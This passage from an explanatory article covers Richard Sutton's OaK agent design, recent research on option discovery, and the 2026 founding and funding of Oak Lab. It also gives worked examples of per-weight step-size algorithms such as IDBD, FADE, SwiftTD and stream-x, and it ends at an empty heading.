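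Sutton's general answer is to generate many new features and test them. Testing takes a long time because the agent can't tell how much a feature helps with planning until it has learned an option for it and a model of that option. Off-policy learning speeds this up a lot by letting the agent test many features in parallel, but it can't test a feature made from other new features until those have stabilized.

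### Why earlier option discovery did not scale

For more than twenty years, researchers have tried to make agents find their own options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the problem as constructing a set of options, each with its starting condition, policy and stopping condition. Two papers from autumn 2026 explain what went wrong with many of these attempts, and both propose better approaches.

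In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) argue that an agent ends up with too many options when each one aims at a whole state. If a robot learns to grab a cup from a cluttered table by recreating a state it has been in before, its goal includes the position of everything else on the table. With ten objects that can each be in three places, there are 59,049 such goals, though the cup itself can be in only three places. Each option is then useful in only a tiny part of the world.

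Their agent detects a sudden rise in novelty and identifies which parts of the image caused it. In one version, it replaces each part in turn with the corresponding part of an earlier, less novel image and checks whether the novelty drops. The new subgoal includes only the parts that caused the rise. On two simpler tasks and *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method did better than both the same method with whole-image goals and agents without options. However, the agent gets its candidate features from existing computer vision tools, including a pretrained network that divides images into objects.

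*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) lists other reasons. Methods that build options from the task reward have nothing to learn from when reward is rare, and methods with hand-made subgoals are only as general as those subgoals. A third group of methods uses the layout of the world, but usually learns it in advance from stored data. That data must already cover the world well, which is what the options were supposed to achieve.

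Their agent, Wayfarer, learns the layout while it plays by looking for features that change slowly as it moves around. In a game with several rooms, for example, a feature that stays almost constant within a room and changes at the door is a good sign of where the agent is. Each feature gives two options, one for raising it and one for lowering it. A countdown timer also changes slowly, but the agent can't control it. To make Wayfarer ignore such things, its features are also trained to help it work out which actions it took.

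On ten of the hardest Atari games, Wayfarer got the best results so far for an agent learning from a single stream of experience, using the same settings for every game. It gained most on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where the player has to explore for a long time. It seemed to use options mainly at the edge of the areas it had explored and to go back to single actions once an area was familiar.

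Its options belong to the same family as the eigenoptions that came third in the four-room comparison. Machado helped develop eigenoptions and also worked on the 2022 study. The two results are compatible because the four-room test measured planning in a world the agent already had a model of, while the Atari games reward an agent for finding things. An agent like OaK has to both plan and find things, and a bonus based on reward probably isn't enough for finding them.

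### Keeping the number of options down

More options make an agent more capable but also give it more to choose from. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) notes that the more skills an agent without a model has, the more experience it needs for each new one. A model lets the agent rule out many options without trying them.

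But the models take up space too. In the 2022 design, every option has a table that predicts each feature at the end of the option from each feature at its start. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million numbers. If each feature also has its own option, the tables contain a trillion numbers, which is as large as the whole agent Oak Lab wants to build. The planner would also have to look up 10,000 options for every state it considers.

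Sutton's answer is to pose subproblems only for the highest-ranked features and to discard whatever isn't useful. In the 2022 study, an option is useful if it scores highest in the planning formula's comparison in at least one state. Deciding which states and options the planner should consider is harder, and Sutton and colleagues wrote that methods for judging this were "yet to be invented".

Piriyakulkij and colleagues' agent starts out assuming that each option will achieve its own goal and leave most other things unchanged. This makes models much easier to learn, so the agent needs much less experience. The assumption is usually about right, since driving to the charger seldom changes anything in the cold store. A similar assumption might let OaK store far fewer numbers, though Sutton might object that it builds in knowledge about our world.

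### Too much structure for a bitter lesson

Right after the August 2025 talk, several researchers discussed it on the podcast TalkRL. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton spent so long warning against built-in structure and then described an agent with so much of it. He and Alex Goldie argued that a large enough network with a memory, trained on enough tasks, can learn on its own how to plan and how to learn. They pointed to language models, which learn from examples in their context although nobody designed a component to do this.

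OaK doesn't directly contradict "The Bitter Lesson", because options, subtasks and planning are methods for finding ideas, not ideas about the world. Sutton said in his talk that he doesn't mind people building things in, as long as they aren't proud of it. But the essay's argument is based on what worked at scale, and by that standard Beck and Goldie have the better evidence, because large networks with little built-in structure have worked extremely well and nobody has run OaK at any scale.

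Beck also saw a conflict between two things Sutton wants. An agent that learns how to learn normally does so over many tasks before release, which is the kind of advance training Sutton would rather avoid. OaK is supposed to learn its step sizes from the same stream of experience as everything else, so it doesn't strictly need that phase. Without it, though, a new agent will start out as a poor learner. Squirrels, a favourite example among Sutton's allies, don't start that way. Goldie pointed out that evolution has prepared a baby squirrel's brain, so it isn't a network with random weights.

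The podcast's host, Robin Chauhan, was surprised that other agents played so little part in the design. His point is fair because OaK has no special way of dealing with other agents, even though the big world hypothesis relies on them to explain why the world is so complex.

### Partial implementations

No published system runs the full cycle. The closest ones each leave out something different:

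| System | Features | Subtasks | Model and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues | Supplied, one per cell | Doorways chosen by hand | Learns models and plans with them |
| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | Supplied as a list of objects | Supplied goals, plus intermediate steps from a language model | Learns a model and practises inside it |
| Bagaria and colleagues | Candidates from computer vision tools | Found by the agent | Averages each option's past reward, but doesn't plan |
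| Lintunen and Machado | Learned from pixels | Found by the agent | None |

AgentOWL, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, is the only recent agent with a model that predicts the results of whole options. The model consists of short programs that a language model writes and the agent weights according to its experience. The agent practises in this model and uses what it learns there to explore the real game, relying on this practice less as its real skills improve.

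In a simulated block-stacking task and three Atari games, AgentOWL mastered more goals with less experience than competing methods. Mastery meant succeeding in more than half of the last 100 attempts. But the researchers chose the goals and arranged them from easy to hard, so the agent never had to decide what was worth learning.

In an interview with Sequoia Capital in October 2026, Sutton said that no agent in the field had learned a model and then planned with it. That is too strong, since DeepMind's MuZero learned a model for Go, chess and Atari games in 2019 and used it to search ahead, though only one action at a time. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models with abstractions that the agent discovers itself. AgentOWL doesn't contradict this narrower claim either, because its abstractions come from people and a language model.

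Wayfarer comes closest to discovering its own abstractions, but it has no transition model. It also depends on replay, which Sutton wants to avoid. Its options end at random, with the same probability at every step, instead of learning when to stop.

Options have also spread to language model agents. In *LAGO* (2026), an option is a reusable sub-agent with a job description, a set of tools, a stopping condition and a way of checking its result. A main agent splits up a task and decides whether to use an existing sub-agent or create a new one. Like OaK, it has to remove the duplicates and useless entries that build up in its library. But a language model supplies the behaviour, so the system can add new skills without learning them by trial and error.

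### What a world model should predict

In the AI industry, "world model" often means a network that generates the next moments of a video or a physical scene. Sutton criticised this usage on 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, six days after he announced Oak Lab. He called it extremely narrow to think of a world model as a low-level physics simulator, according to Hu (胡) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026), a Chinese news report on the talk. Sutton reserves the word "model" for a transition model and considers it a misuse to call just any neural network a model.

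His example of a question that a model should answer was "If I take this job, will I be happy?" In OaK's terms, taking the job is an option that may last for years, and the model predicts only the features that matter at the end. A simulator that moved ahead in steps of a fifteenth of a second would need almost half a billion predictions to cover the first year, each based on the last. Even if each prediction had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting just the first 1,000 right would be about 37%.

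To catch something, a robot still needs to predict what will happen in the next tenth of a second. OaK allows for this because single actions are also options, with their own models. Sutton objects to modeling only single actions.

He also told the Shanghai audience that the agent should have complete control over defining its own subproblems. He said that OaK's loop already closes in theory, but that nobody can build it yet, and that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. He and Carmack had hoped to have a prototype by 2030, slightly earlier than his shortest estimate.

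## The founding and funding of Oak Lab, 2026

Sutton and Javed started Oak Lab in 2026 to try to build OaK. Six days after they announced the company, Sutton told the Shanghai conference in July that nobody could build OaK yet. In November Javed announced that several venture capital firms had invested, but the amount isn't public.

### The reasons for leaving Keen

On 13 July Sutton wrote on X that he and Javed had "broken away to start our own startup", according to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*. He explained the split by saying that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from run-time experience, but that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient". The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes the post at greatest length, including Sutton's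 view that more tweaks won't be enough for AI's more ambitious goals and his call for "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking".

He didn't say that Carmack would settle for tweaks, and Carmack had questioned backpropagation himself in 2025. They disagreed more clearly over replay. Keen's robot replayed stored experience, and Carmack doubted that an agent could learn varied tasks without doing so. According to Oak Lab's website, as summarised by BetaKit, the company's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, an approach that was still in dispute at Keen.

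It is less clear how thorough the reworking will be. In the October interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton described continual backpropagation as "exactly like backprop", except that it keeps adding new units with random weights. The other half of his remedy, a separate step size for every weight, goes back to his 1992 IDBD algorithm, which Oak Lab's first research post extends to neural networks. Both changes keep the networks, weights and gradients. But Javed thinks a developer would have to train a new language model from scratch rather than start updating an existing one with these algorithms, because they learn how to learn at the same time as they learn everything else.

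On 19 July, reporters in Shanghai asked Sutton why he was starting a company now. In answers published by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he said that three good years at another for-profit company, evidently Keen, had made him realise that a separate organisation would allow more focus on a particular line of research. That makes sense, because Keen listed only six researchers in 2025, and six people can't easily build both an agent that stores everything and one that stores nothing.

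### The company and the non-profit

Oak Lab is a for-profit company, but Sutton is also continuing with the Openmind Research Institute, which he announced in June 2023. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, Golob (2023) described the institute as an open-source research organisation.

Sutton told Yicai that the two complement each other and that both aim to understand how intelligence works and share that understanding with the world. He believes that a technology benefits more people when knowledge of it spreads widely, and that openness about advanced work lowers the risk of misuse. The second belief is contentious, because publishing a dangerous method also helps people who would misuse it.

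The company is meant to bring in the large resources this kind of research needs. Sutton said that some core technical information will need short-term protection as patents, though he doesn't think anyone can keep a technical secret in the long run. He also said that selling products based on valuable new ideas will pay for further research.

A patent, though, requires the applicant to describe the invention publicly. In return, the applicant can stop others from using it, usually for up to 20 years from the filing date, which is a long time in AI. The interview appeared in Chinese, so Sutton may have said "proprietary", which also covers trade secrets. If Oak Lab patents a method, other researchers can read about it but may need a licence to use it, whereas they can't build on a secret method until someone publishes or rediscovers it.

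Openmind and Oak Lab also overlap, since Sutton is a founder of both and both aim to develop agents that learn from experience. If he thinks of a better way to create features, Openmind could publish it or Oak Lab could protect it as property. He didn't tell the reporters how he would choose. Oak Lab has at least started by sharing its work, with a research post that was already public when the company launched.

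One Openmind project, a "robot kindergarten" in Beijing with Tashan Technology (他山科技), looks clearly separate. Sutton says ordinary robots break easily when they learn by trial and error, because they are built to carry out fixed instructions precisely. The project aims to build robots that can experiment for months, whereas existing ones last only days. He compares this to the years small children spend learning to walk and grasp things. Keen had the same problem with breakage, on a much smaller scale, with its joystick robot.

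### A deliberately small team

Oak Lab is a Canadian company, based in Toronto according to The Decoder. In October Javed said it was hiring, but that he and Sutton already had most of the first team in mind, people who had thought about the same ideas for a long time. He said he wants to grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three", so perhaps 5 to 15 people, because everyone they hire has to come to share his and Sutton's view, and not everyone does. Sutton added that they want to be "super aligned", meaning that the team should agree on where it is going.

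A team that already agrees on its approach doesn't have to keep arguing about whether to use replay. That agreement probably suits the Alberta Plan too, because most of the plan's later steps depend on the earlier ones. But Sutton complained in 2023 about groupthink in the AI industry, and a company that hires people who already agree with it can easily develop its own. Oak Lab needs people who disagree with Sutton and will raise objections, as Carmack did to streaming learning.

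The founders haven't described a product. Alfred Lin, one of the two Sequoia partners who interviewed them, asked what kind of company they were building if everything went right. Sutton replied with research goals: continual learning, then abstractions, planning and reasoning, and with those "sort of true intelligence". Earlier in the interview, he had said a learning agent could control a robot, route data through the internet, or serve as a phone assistant that gradually learns what its owner wants. An assistant could be useful long before the full OaK design works, so it might be the quickest of these to earn money.

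Lin also pointed out that the big AI labs have far more resources. Javed answered that they are stuck in what he called a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger change could make them better. He argued that new algorithms won't match the best current models at first, and that the big labs are too committed to their products to accept a period of worse results.

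This may explain why a big lab wouldn't start such a project, but a big lab could still copy a method that Oak Lab had shown to work. The more openly Sutton publishes, the easier copying becomes, which is presumably one reason he wants some protection. Big labs can also support long-term research of this kind, as DeepMind did when it paid for Sutton's Edmonton office for more than five years. But DeepMind then closed the office, citing cost, which is closer to what Javed would predict.

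### The November round

In July Sutton told reporters that fundraising was going well but nothing was final. Javed announced the funding on social media in November. Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Amplify Partners led the round, and Flying Fish Ventures also took part, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026). Radical wouldn't tell BetaKit how much the firms had invested, and Sequoia and Amplify didn't reply before publication.

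In December, Radical partner Daniel Mulet published the firm's reasons for backing Oak Lab. He described the lab's mission as making it possible for AI systems to learn from experience, and argued that the research could help realize more of AI's economic potential. BetaKit adds that it makes sense to back people who might reduce the cost of AI, because training the best models keeps getting more expensive and forecasters expect data centres to use twice as much energy by 2030. Neither argument addresses how likely the research is to succeed.

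A venture investor can have good reason to back a company that will probably fail, if the payoff from success is large enough. As an invented example, suppose a firm pays $10 million for a tenth of a company that would be worth $50 billion if its idea worked and nothing if it didn't. Ignoring later funding rounds, which would shrink the firm's share, that tenth would be worth $5 billion if the idea worked, so the firm would break even on average with just a 0.2% chance of success. An investment from Sequoia is therefore weak evidence that Sequoia expects Oak Lab to succeed.

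Sequoia has also invested in several alternatives to today's language models. It co-led Keen's first funding round in 2022, as Amii reported. It also backed Flapping Airplanes, a lab that wants models to learn from much less data. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Sequoia calls this the bottleneck to the next level of AI. In 2026 it backed both Sutton and his former student David Silver, whose companies disagree about where an agent should get its experience.

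The October interview was also part of Oak Lab's fundraising, or at least took place alongside it. Sutton mentioned during the interview that he had talked to his hosts about investing that day. Lin and his colleague Sonya Huang were therefore questioning the founders of a company their firm might invest in, on the firm's own podcast. They pressed Sutton and Javed on several points, but the interview isn't an independent assessment.

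Sutton told the Shanghai reporters that after the boom in language models, investors and industry are eager to find the next breakthrough. He predicted that in eight years learning from experience will be as widely accepted as language models are now. He was raising money at the time, but the investments in similar companies suggest he was right about the eagerness.

### Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs

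David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, left and started Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round, as Kahn reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Flying Fish had been the company's first investor. In July Ineffable announced a deal with Google Cloud for computing power, and by September it had added six senior people as cofounders, four of them from DeepMind. Its $1.1 billion would fund Oak Lab for about 73 years if Oak Lab had 15 people and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing.

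In 2025, Sutton and Silver wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a paper on agents that learn from their own interactions, unlike language models, which learn from human data. Sutton presented its ideas that year in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, his first big public talk after the Turing Award. Both companies grew out of this view but apply it differently. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write that Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience. It will have no pre-training and won't imitate people. This is stricter than Javed's position, which allows any amount of pre-training. But Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it", and Sutton and Javed object to worlds that people build.

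Huang told them in the interview that some of the newest self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, and that it works well. Javed replied that this depends on engineers, who had to build the simulation, find where it differed from real roads, and fix it, probably several times. He wants agents to learn from "simulators they make themselves", which they can correct from experience when a prediction turns out wrong. Sutton objected that the real world is so complex that any simulation of it is "microscopic".

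Training AI in simulated worlds has worked very well where the simulation can be exact. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and Sutton said this made him feel vindicated. He complained to Yicai that the industry then turned to human data and neglected what AlphaZero had shown about learning from simulated experience. A computer can reproduce the rules of a board game or a mathematical proof exactly, so Ineffable's method could achieve a lot in mathematics and programming without facing Javed's objection. Oak Lab's approach has more to offer where nobody can write down the rules, as with a warehouse robot whose wheels are wearing out.

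Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs. The Next Web describes the company as a $1 billion bet on world models, networks that predict what will happen next. LeCun wants them to predict an abstract summary of the situation, rather than every pixel, which the system can use for planning. Sutton's complaint about low-level physics simulators therefore doesn't really apply to LeCun, and in Shanghai Sutton named AMI Labs among the companies that concentrate on learning from experience.

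Sutton and LeCun mean different things by experience. V-JEPA 2, a world model that LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could not affect what happened in those videos. An agent in Sutton's Alberta Plan learns from the results of its own actions, and its goals come from reward. LeCun has long argued that a system should learn most of what it knows by watching, and that reinforcement learning should play only a small part because it needs too many trials.

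## Oak Lab's first research post and its 1992 origin

Oak Lab launched with a research post on how a network should decide which weights to change when a prediction is wrong. Sutton and Javed argue that the standard methods change far too many, including weights attached to pure noise. Their remedy extends Sutton's 1992 algorithm, IDBD.

### How noise gets into the weights

Suppose the warehouse robot predicts how much its braking distance will differ from the average of 15 centimetres. The correct prediction is +5 in the cold store and −5 in the main hall. The robot has two inputs. A temperature sensor gives 1 in the cold store and −1 in the hall, and a faulty lamp gives 1 or −1 at random. The prediction is a weighted sum of the two inputs, so the correct weights are 5 for the temperature sensor and 0 for the lamp.

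Both weights start at zero. At its first stop in the cold store, with the lamp at 1, the robot predicts 0 and misses by 5. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight by the step size times the error times that weight's input. With a step size of 0.1, both weights go up by 0.5.

That's reasonable after one stop, since there is no evidence yet that the lamp is irrelevant. But gradient descent still corrects the lamp's weight just as strongly after ten thousand stops.

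One lamp does little harm, but a thousand would disrupt the learning. After the first stop each lamp would have a weight of 0.5, and at the next stop their weighted values would typically add up to about 16 in one direction or the other, three times the size of the quantity the robot is trying to predict. An engineer would have to set the step size below 0.002 to keep the learning stable. The temperature is easy to learn from, but because it shares a step size with the lamps, the robot would need about 700 stops at 0.001 to bring its temperature weight halfway to the correct value.

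Adam, the optimizer most developers use, scales each weight's changes by the recent size of its gradients. That doesn't help here, because the temperature and the lamp always have gradients of the same size. Adam also averages recent gradients, which cancels only part of the lamp's random signal. If the lamp were usually at 0 and flashed only occasionally, Adam would make larger changes to the lamp's weight because its average gradient would be small.

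The Next Web reports that Sutton and Javed make this complaint about both methods. They want selective credit assignment, in which an error mostly changes the weights whose inputs help predict the outcome.

### Learning the step size by gradient descent

Robert Jacobs had already given every weight its own step size in the 1980s with a method called delta-bar-delta. Willamette University's *Delta-Bar-Delta (Jacobs)* explains that the method compares a weight's current gradient with an average of its earlier ones. The step size goes up if the two point the same way and down if they point in opposite directions. The method has three constants to set by hand, and it works only on batches of data, so an agent that learns from each moment as it arrives can't use it.

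Sutton's *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent* (1992) presented a version that works one example at a time and has a single constant. The "bias" in the title refers to the assumptions a learner starts with before it sees the data. A large step size for an input amounts to an assumption that the input matters.

IDBD is for a learner that computes a weighted sum. Call the inputs $x_i$, the weights $w_i$ and the error $\delta$, which is the right answer minus the prediction. Each weight has its own step size, which IDBD stores as an exponential:

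$$\alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}$$

The algorithm adjusts $\beta_i$, so the step size can never become negative. Adding a fixed amount to $\beta_i$ changes the step size by the same percentage whether the step size is 0.1 or 0.0001.

The next part is to find out whether a larger $\beta_i$ would have made the current error smaller. A larger $\beta_i$ in the past would have given a different weight now, and the weight affects the prediction through its input. By the chain rule, the direction that reduces half the squared error is

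$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \beta_i}\,\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2 \approx \delta\,x_i\,h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{\partial w_i}{\partial \beta_i}$$

The quantity $h_i$ measures how much the weight would differ now if its step size had been slightly larger all along. IDBD calculates this approximately by assuming that each step size affects only its own weight, although changing one weight changes the error, which then changes all the other weights. Tracking all those effects for 1,000 weights would take a million numbers, while IDBD uses only 1,000.

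To keep $h_i$ up to date, differentiate the ordinary weight update, $w_i + e^{\beta_i}\delta x_i$, with respect to $\beta_i$. The old weight contributes $h_i$, the exponential contributes $\alpha_i \delta x_i$, and the error contributes $-\alpha_i x_i^2 h_i$, because a larger weight would have made the error smaller. Together with the weight update, this gives the whole algorithm:

$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i\,h_i$$

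$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[1-\alpha_i x_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

The new constant $\theta$ is the meta step size, which sets how fast the step sizes change. The bracket with a plus sign equals zero when the expression inside it is negative, which keeps the learning stable.

The third equation makes $h_i$ a fading sum of the weight's recent changes. The first equation compares this sum with the weight's change on the new example, which is proportional to $\delta x_i$. If both have the same sign, the earlier changes were in the right direction but too small, so the step size grows. If the signs differ, the earlier changes overshot or responded to noise, so the step size shrinks.

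Sutton also describes the algorithm as an incremental form of hold-one-out cross-validation, a standard statistical check that tests a model on an example left out of its training. IDBD uses each new example to test its earlier changes before training on it. The term "online cross-validation" in Amii's description of OaK refers to this kind of test.

### Six stops with the lamp

Both of the robot's step sizes start at 0.1, and both weights and traces start at zero. $\theta$ is 0.05, large enough to show an effect quickly. The first stop changes each weight by 0.5, as before, and leaves each trace at 0.5. The step sizes don't change yet, because there were no earlier changes to test.

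At the second stop the robot is still in the cold store, but the lamp's input is now −1. The two weights cancel, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 5 again. The temperature's $\beta$ rises by 0.05 × 5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125, which multiplies its step size by 1.13. The lamp's $\beta$ falls by the same amount because its input is negative, which multiplies its step size by 0.88. The temperature's weight then rises by another 0.57, while the lamp's drops by 0.44, almost back to zero.

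The next four stops continue in the same way:

| Stop | Temperature | Lamp | Error | Step size, temperature | Step size, lamp | Weight, temperature | Weight, lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 5.00 | 0.113 | 0.088 | 1.07 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −3.99 | 0.139 | 0.088 | 1.62 | −0.29 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −3.67 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 2.28 | 0.01 |
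| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.71 | 0.231 | 0.083 | 2.91 | 0.23 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −1.86 | 0.279 | 0.084 | 3.42 | 0.39 |

After the same six stops, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 has weights of 2.38 and 0.58, both further off than IDBD's.

At the sixth stop the lamp's step size rose slightly because the lamp had matched the temperature sensor three times in a row, which made it look useful. The effect of such coincidences doesn't last, because whenever chance pushes the lamp's weight away from zero, the lamp starts adding errors, and later corrections tend to move the weight back.

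The temperature's step size won't keep growing either. If its weight goes past 5, the corrections change sign and the step size comes down.

### The 1992 experiment and a rerun

Sutton tested IDBD on a problem with 20 random inputs, of which only five mattered. Their correct weights were 1 or −1, and one of the five changed sign after every 20 examples, so a learner had to keep adapting to do well. IDBD had less than half the error of gradient descent with the best single step size. After a long run, the five useful inputs had step sizes of about 0.13, and the other 15 had step sizes close to zero. Sutton then tried a range of fixed step sizes for the useful inputs and found that about 0.13 was the best.

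*Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) reports results on the same problem over 200,000 steps, with carefully chosen settings for every method. The average squared error was 3.63 for gradient descent and 1.49 for IDBD.

That is close to the best one could hope for, even though IDBD started with no information about which inputs mattered. Each change of sign adds about 4 to the squared error. A learner designed to use only the five inputs that mattered, with the best fixed step size, would remove about a seventh of its squared error with each update. The error from one change of sign would then add up to 4 × 7 = 28, or 1.4 per example over 20 examples. A learner that uses the same step size for all 20 inputs can remove only about 1/22 of its squared error with each update.

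The same year, Sutton also took the idea back to psychology, his first subject. In *Adaptation of Cue-Specific Learning Rates in Network Models of Human Category Learning*, Gluck, Glauthier and Sutton (1992) gave each cue its own learning rate to model how people come to attend to the relevant ones. Someone learning to identify mushrooms, for instance, might learn quickly from the colour of the gills and come to ignore the day's weather.

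### How far step sizes cure forgetting

Sutton's cure for forgetting, as he described it to Sequoia Capital, combines learned step sizes with continual backpropagation. A small step size can protect old knowledge, which the new units injected by continual backpropagation don't do.

A robot might have a weight of 5 that it needs only in the cold store. If it then works in the hall for 100,000 updates, each update moves that weight in a random direction by the step size times a gradient of about 1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight will typically have drifted by about 3, so most of the knowledge is gone. With a step size of 0.0001, it will typically have drifted by about 0.03.

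This only partly answers Carmack's worry that billions of small changes will eventually destroy what an agent knows, because after a billion random updates the drift is back to about 3 even with the smaller step size. Sparse features protect knowledge better. If an input is exactly zero in the hall, IDBD doesn't change that input's weight, step size or trace while the robot is there.

A well-protected weight is also slow to start learning again, because the trace shrinks along with the step size. Suppose the lamp's step size had fallen to 0.0001 and an electrician then wired the lamp to the cold store's thermostat. With the settings from the table and an error that stayed near 5, the step size would take about 100 stops to double, compared with four or five if it had started at 0.1.

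A more serious limitation is that IDBD reduces the error on the next example, and sometimes the best way to do that is to forget. The robot that can store only one number and spends 20 stops in the hall and 20 in the cold store gets long runs of errors in the same direction. IDBD would respond by raising the step size, so the robot would adapt faster after each doorway but also overwrite the other room's distance faster. It needs an input that distinguishes the rooms. Learned step sizes can protect knowledge stored in separate features, but something else has to create those features.

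### Learning how fast to forget

Weight decay makes old information fade by shrinking weights at every update. FADE, a method from Ramesh and colleagues, learns what fraction of each weight to remove, using the same derivation as IDBD. A fraction of 0.02 gives a memory of about 50 updates, and 0.9 gives a memory of about one. On the 20-input problem, the fraction settled near 0.02 for useful weights and near 0.9 for useless ones.

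The two methods work well together:

| Method | Error without noise | Error with noisy answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3.63 | 5.12 |
| Gradient descent with fixed decay | 2.73 | 4.09 |
| FADE | 1.65 | 3.04 |
| IDBD | 1.49 | 2.94 |
| IDBD with fixed decay | 1.30 | 2.72 |
| IDBD with FADE | 1.25 | 2.65 |

The noise alone accounts for an error of 1 in the last column, and no learner can remove that.

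Most of the extra gain over IDBD came from adding any decay at all. Learning the decay rate only reduced the error from 1.30 to 1.25. Ramesh and colleagues point out that this problem was designed to show the benefit of learned step sizes, so it's not surprising that IDBD did better than FADE.

In their second test, a network with 256 hidden units learned to imitate another network from one example at a time, without replay. Of the other network's 20 outputs, six never changed, seven changed every 500 steps, and seven changed every 7,500. FADE controlled only the last layer, where it learned to decay weights slowly for stable outputs and quickly for fast-changing ones. It improved on fixed decay for all three groups. Its final error was 0.0073, about half that of AdamW, the best standard method.

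In the third experiment, a network classified a stream of handwritten characters from 47 classes, and the researchers shuffled the labels after every 2,500 images. Over 5 million images, the network got 26% right with gradient descent and 12% with plain Adam. It got 61% with weight clipping, which limits the size of every weight and had been the best method on this problem, and 81% with FADE.

But ordinary gradient descent with a fixed decay on the last layer alone got 80%, as long as the decay rate was right. Nobody seems to have tried this baseline before. So FADE's main advantage here is that it can recover from a poor choice of decay rate, and an engineer who has found a good one gains very little from it.

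### SwiftTD

IDBD assumes that the right answer arrives with each example. In reinforcement learning, a reward may come long after whatever caused it, so an agent that discards its experience needs some other way of remembering what deserves credit. The classic solution is an eligibility trace, a fading record of how active each input has been:

$$z_i \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\,z_i + x_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the record fades. When a temporal-difference error arrives, each weight changes in proportion to its trace instead of its current input. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.8, an input that was active three steps ago still gets 51% of the credit, and the agent doesn't need to store those three steps.

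SwiftTD, which Javed, Sharifnassab and Sutton published in 2024, combines True Online TD(λ), an existing algorithm that uses traces of this kind, with a learned step size for each weight. Learned step sizes can grow too large. Suppose 50 inputs are active, each with a value of 1 and a step size of 0.1, and the prediction is 10 too low. Each weight goes up by 1, so the prediction goes up by 50 and is now 40 too high. SwiftTD limits the combined size of such corrections and lowers the step sizes responsible.

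The three researchers tested SwiftTD on a benchmark in which the learner watches a trained agent play Atari games and predicts the coming reward. Its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier temporal-difference algorithms, even though it used only a weighted sum of its inputs, and it worked well over a wide range of settings. It also improved neural networks when the researchers applied it to the last layer. A prediction benchmark doesn't test the hard part of control, which is that a bad prediction leads to a bad action and then to different data. Swift-Sarsa, which extended SwiftTD to choosing actions in 2025, passed only an artificial test in which two signals among thousands were useful.

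### Deep networks without replay

In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood (2024) took a different route to getting deep reinforcement learning to work from a stream. Popular algorithms usually fail without replay, a problem they called the stream barrier. Their family of algorithms, stream-x, adds the same few techniques to several older methods, including Q-learning and actor-critic, which learns a policy alongside a value function.

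The network starts with most of its weights at zero, so that an update interferes less with what is already there. The agent rescales its observations and rewards as it goes, because it can't compute their averages in advance, and the network also normalizes the signals inside each layer. Eligibility traces carry rewards back to earlier moments. Finally, an optimizer reduces the step size whenever an update threatens to overshoot:

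$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha}{\max\big(1,\ \alpha\,\kappa\,\bar{\delta}\sum_i |z_i|\big)}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the size of the error or 1, whichever is larger, and $\kappa$ is a safety factor. In a network, the trace $z_i$ accumulates the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight. With $\alpha$ = 1, $\kappa$ = 2, an error of 3 and traces that add up to 10, the step size drops to 1/60. The weight changes then add up to 3 × 10/60 = 0.5. They can't add up to more than $1/\kappa$, however large the error is.

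The tests used the same settings for simulated walking robots, other control tasks and Atari games. The stream-x agents learned stably where streaming versions of standard algorithms didn't, and they needed about as much experience as methods that use replay. On simulated dogs, which are hard to control because they have many joints, the stream-x agents achieved the best results of any method without a transition model.

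This is good evidence for Oak Lab's position that deep learning doesn't need replay, but not for its explanation of what is wrong. The stream-x optimizer scales all weight changes down by the same factor. If a lamp and a temperature sensor have equal traces, their weights change equally, so the agent learns without selective credit assignment. Both projects also mainly tested one task or game at a time, so they didn't settle whether a streaming agent can remember a game it hasn't played for a month.

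### NetworkIDBD

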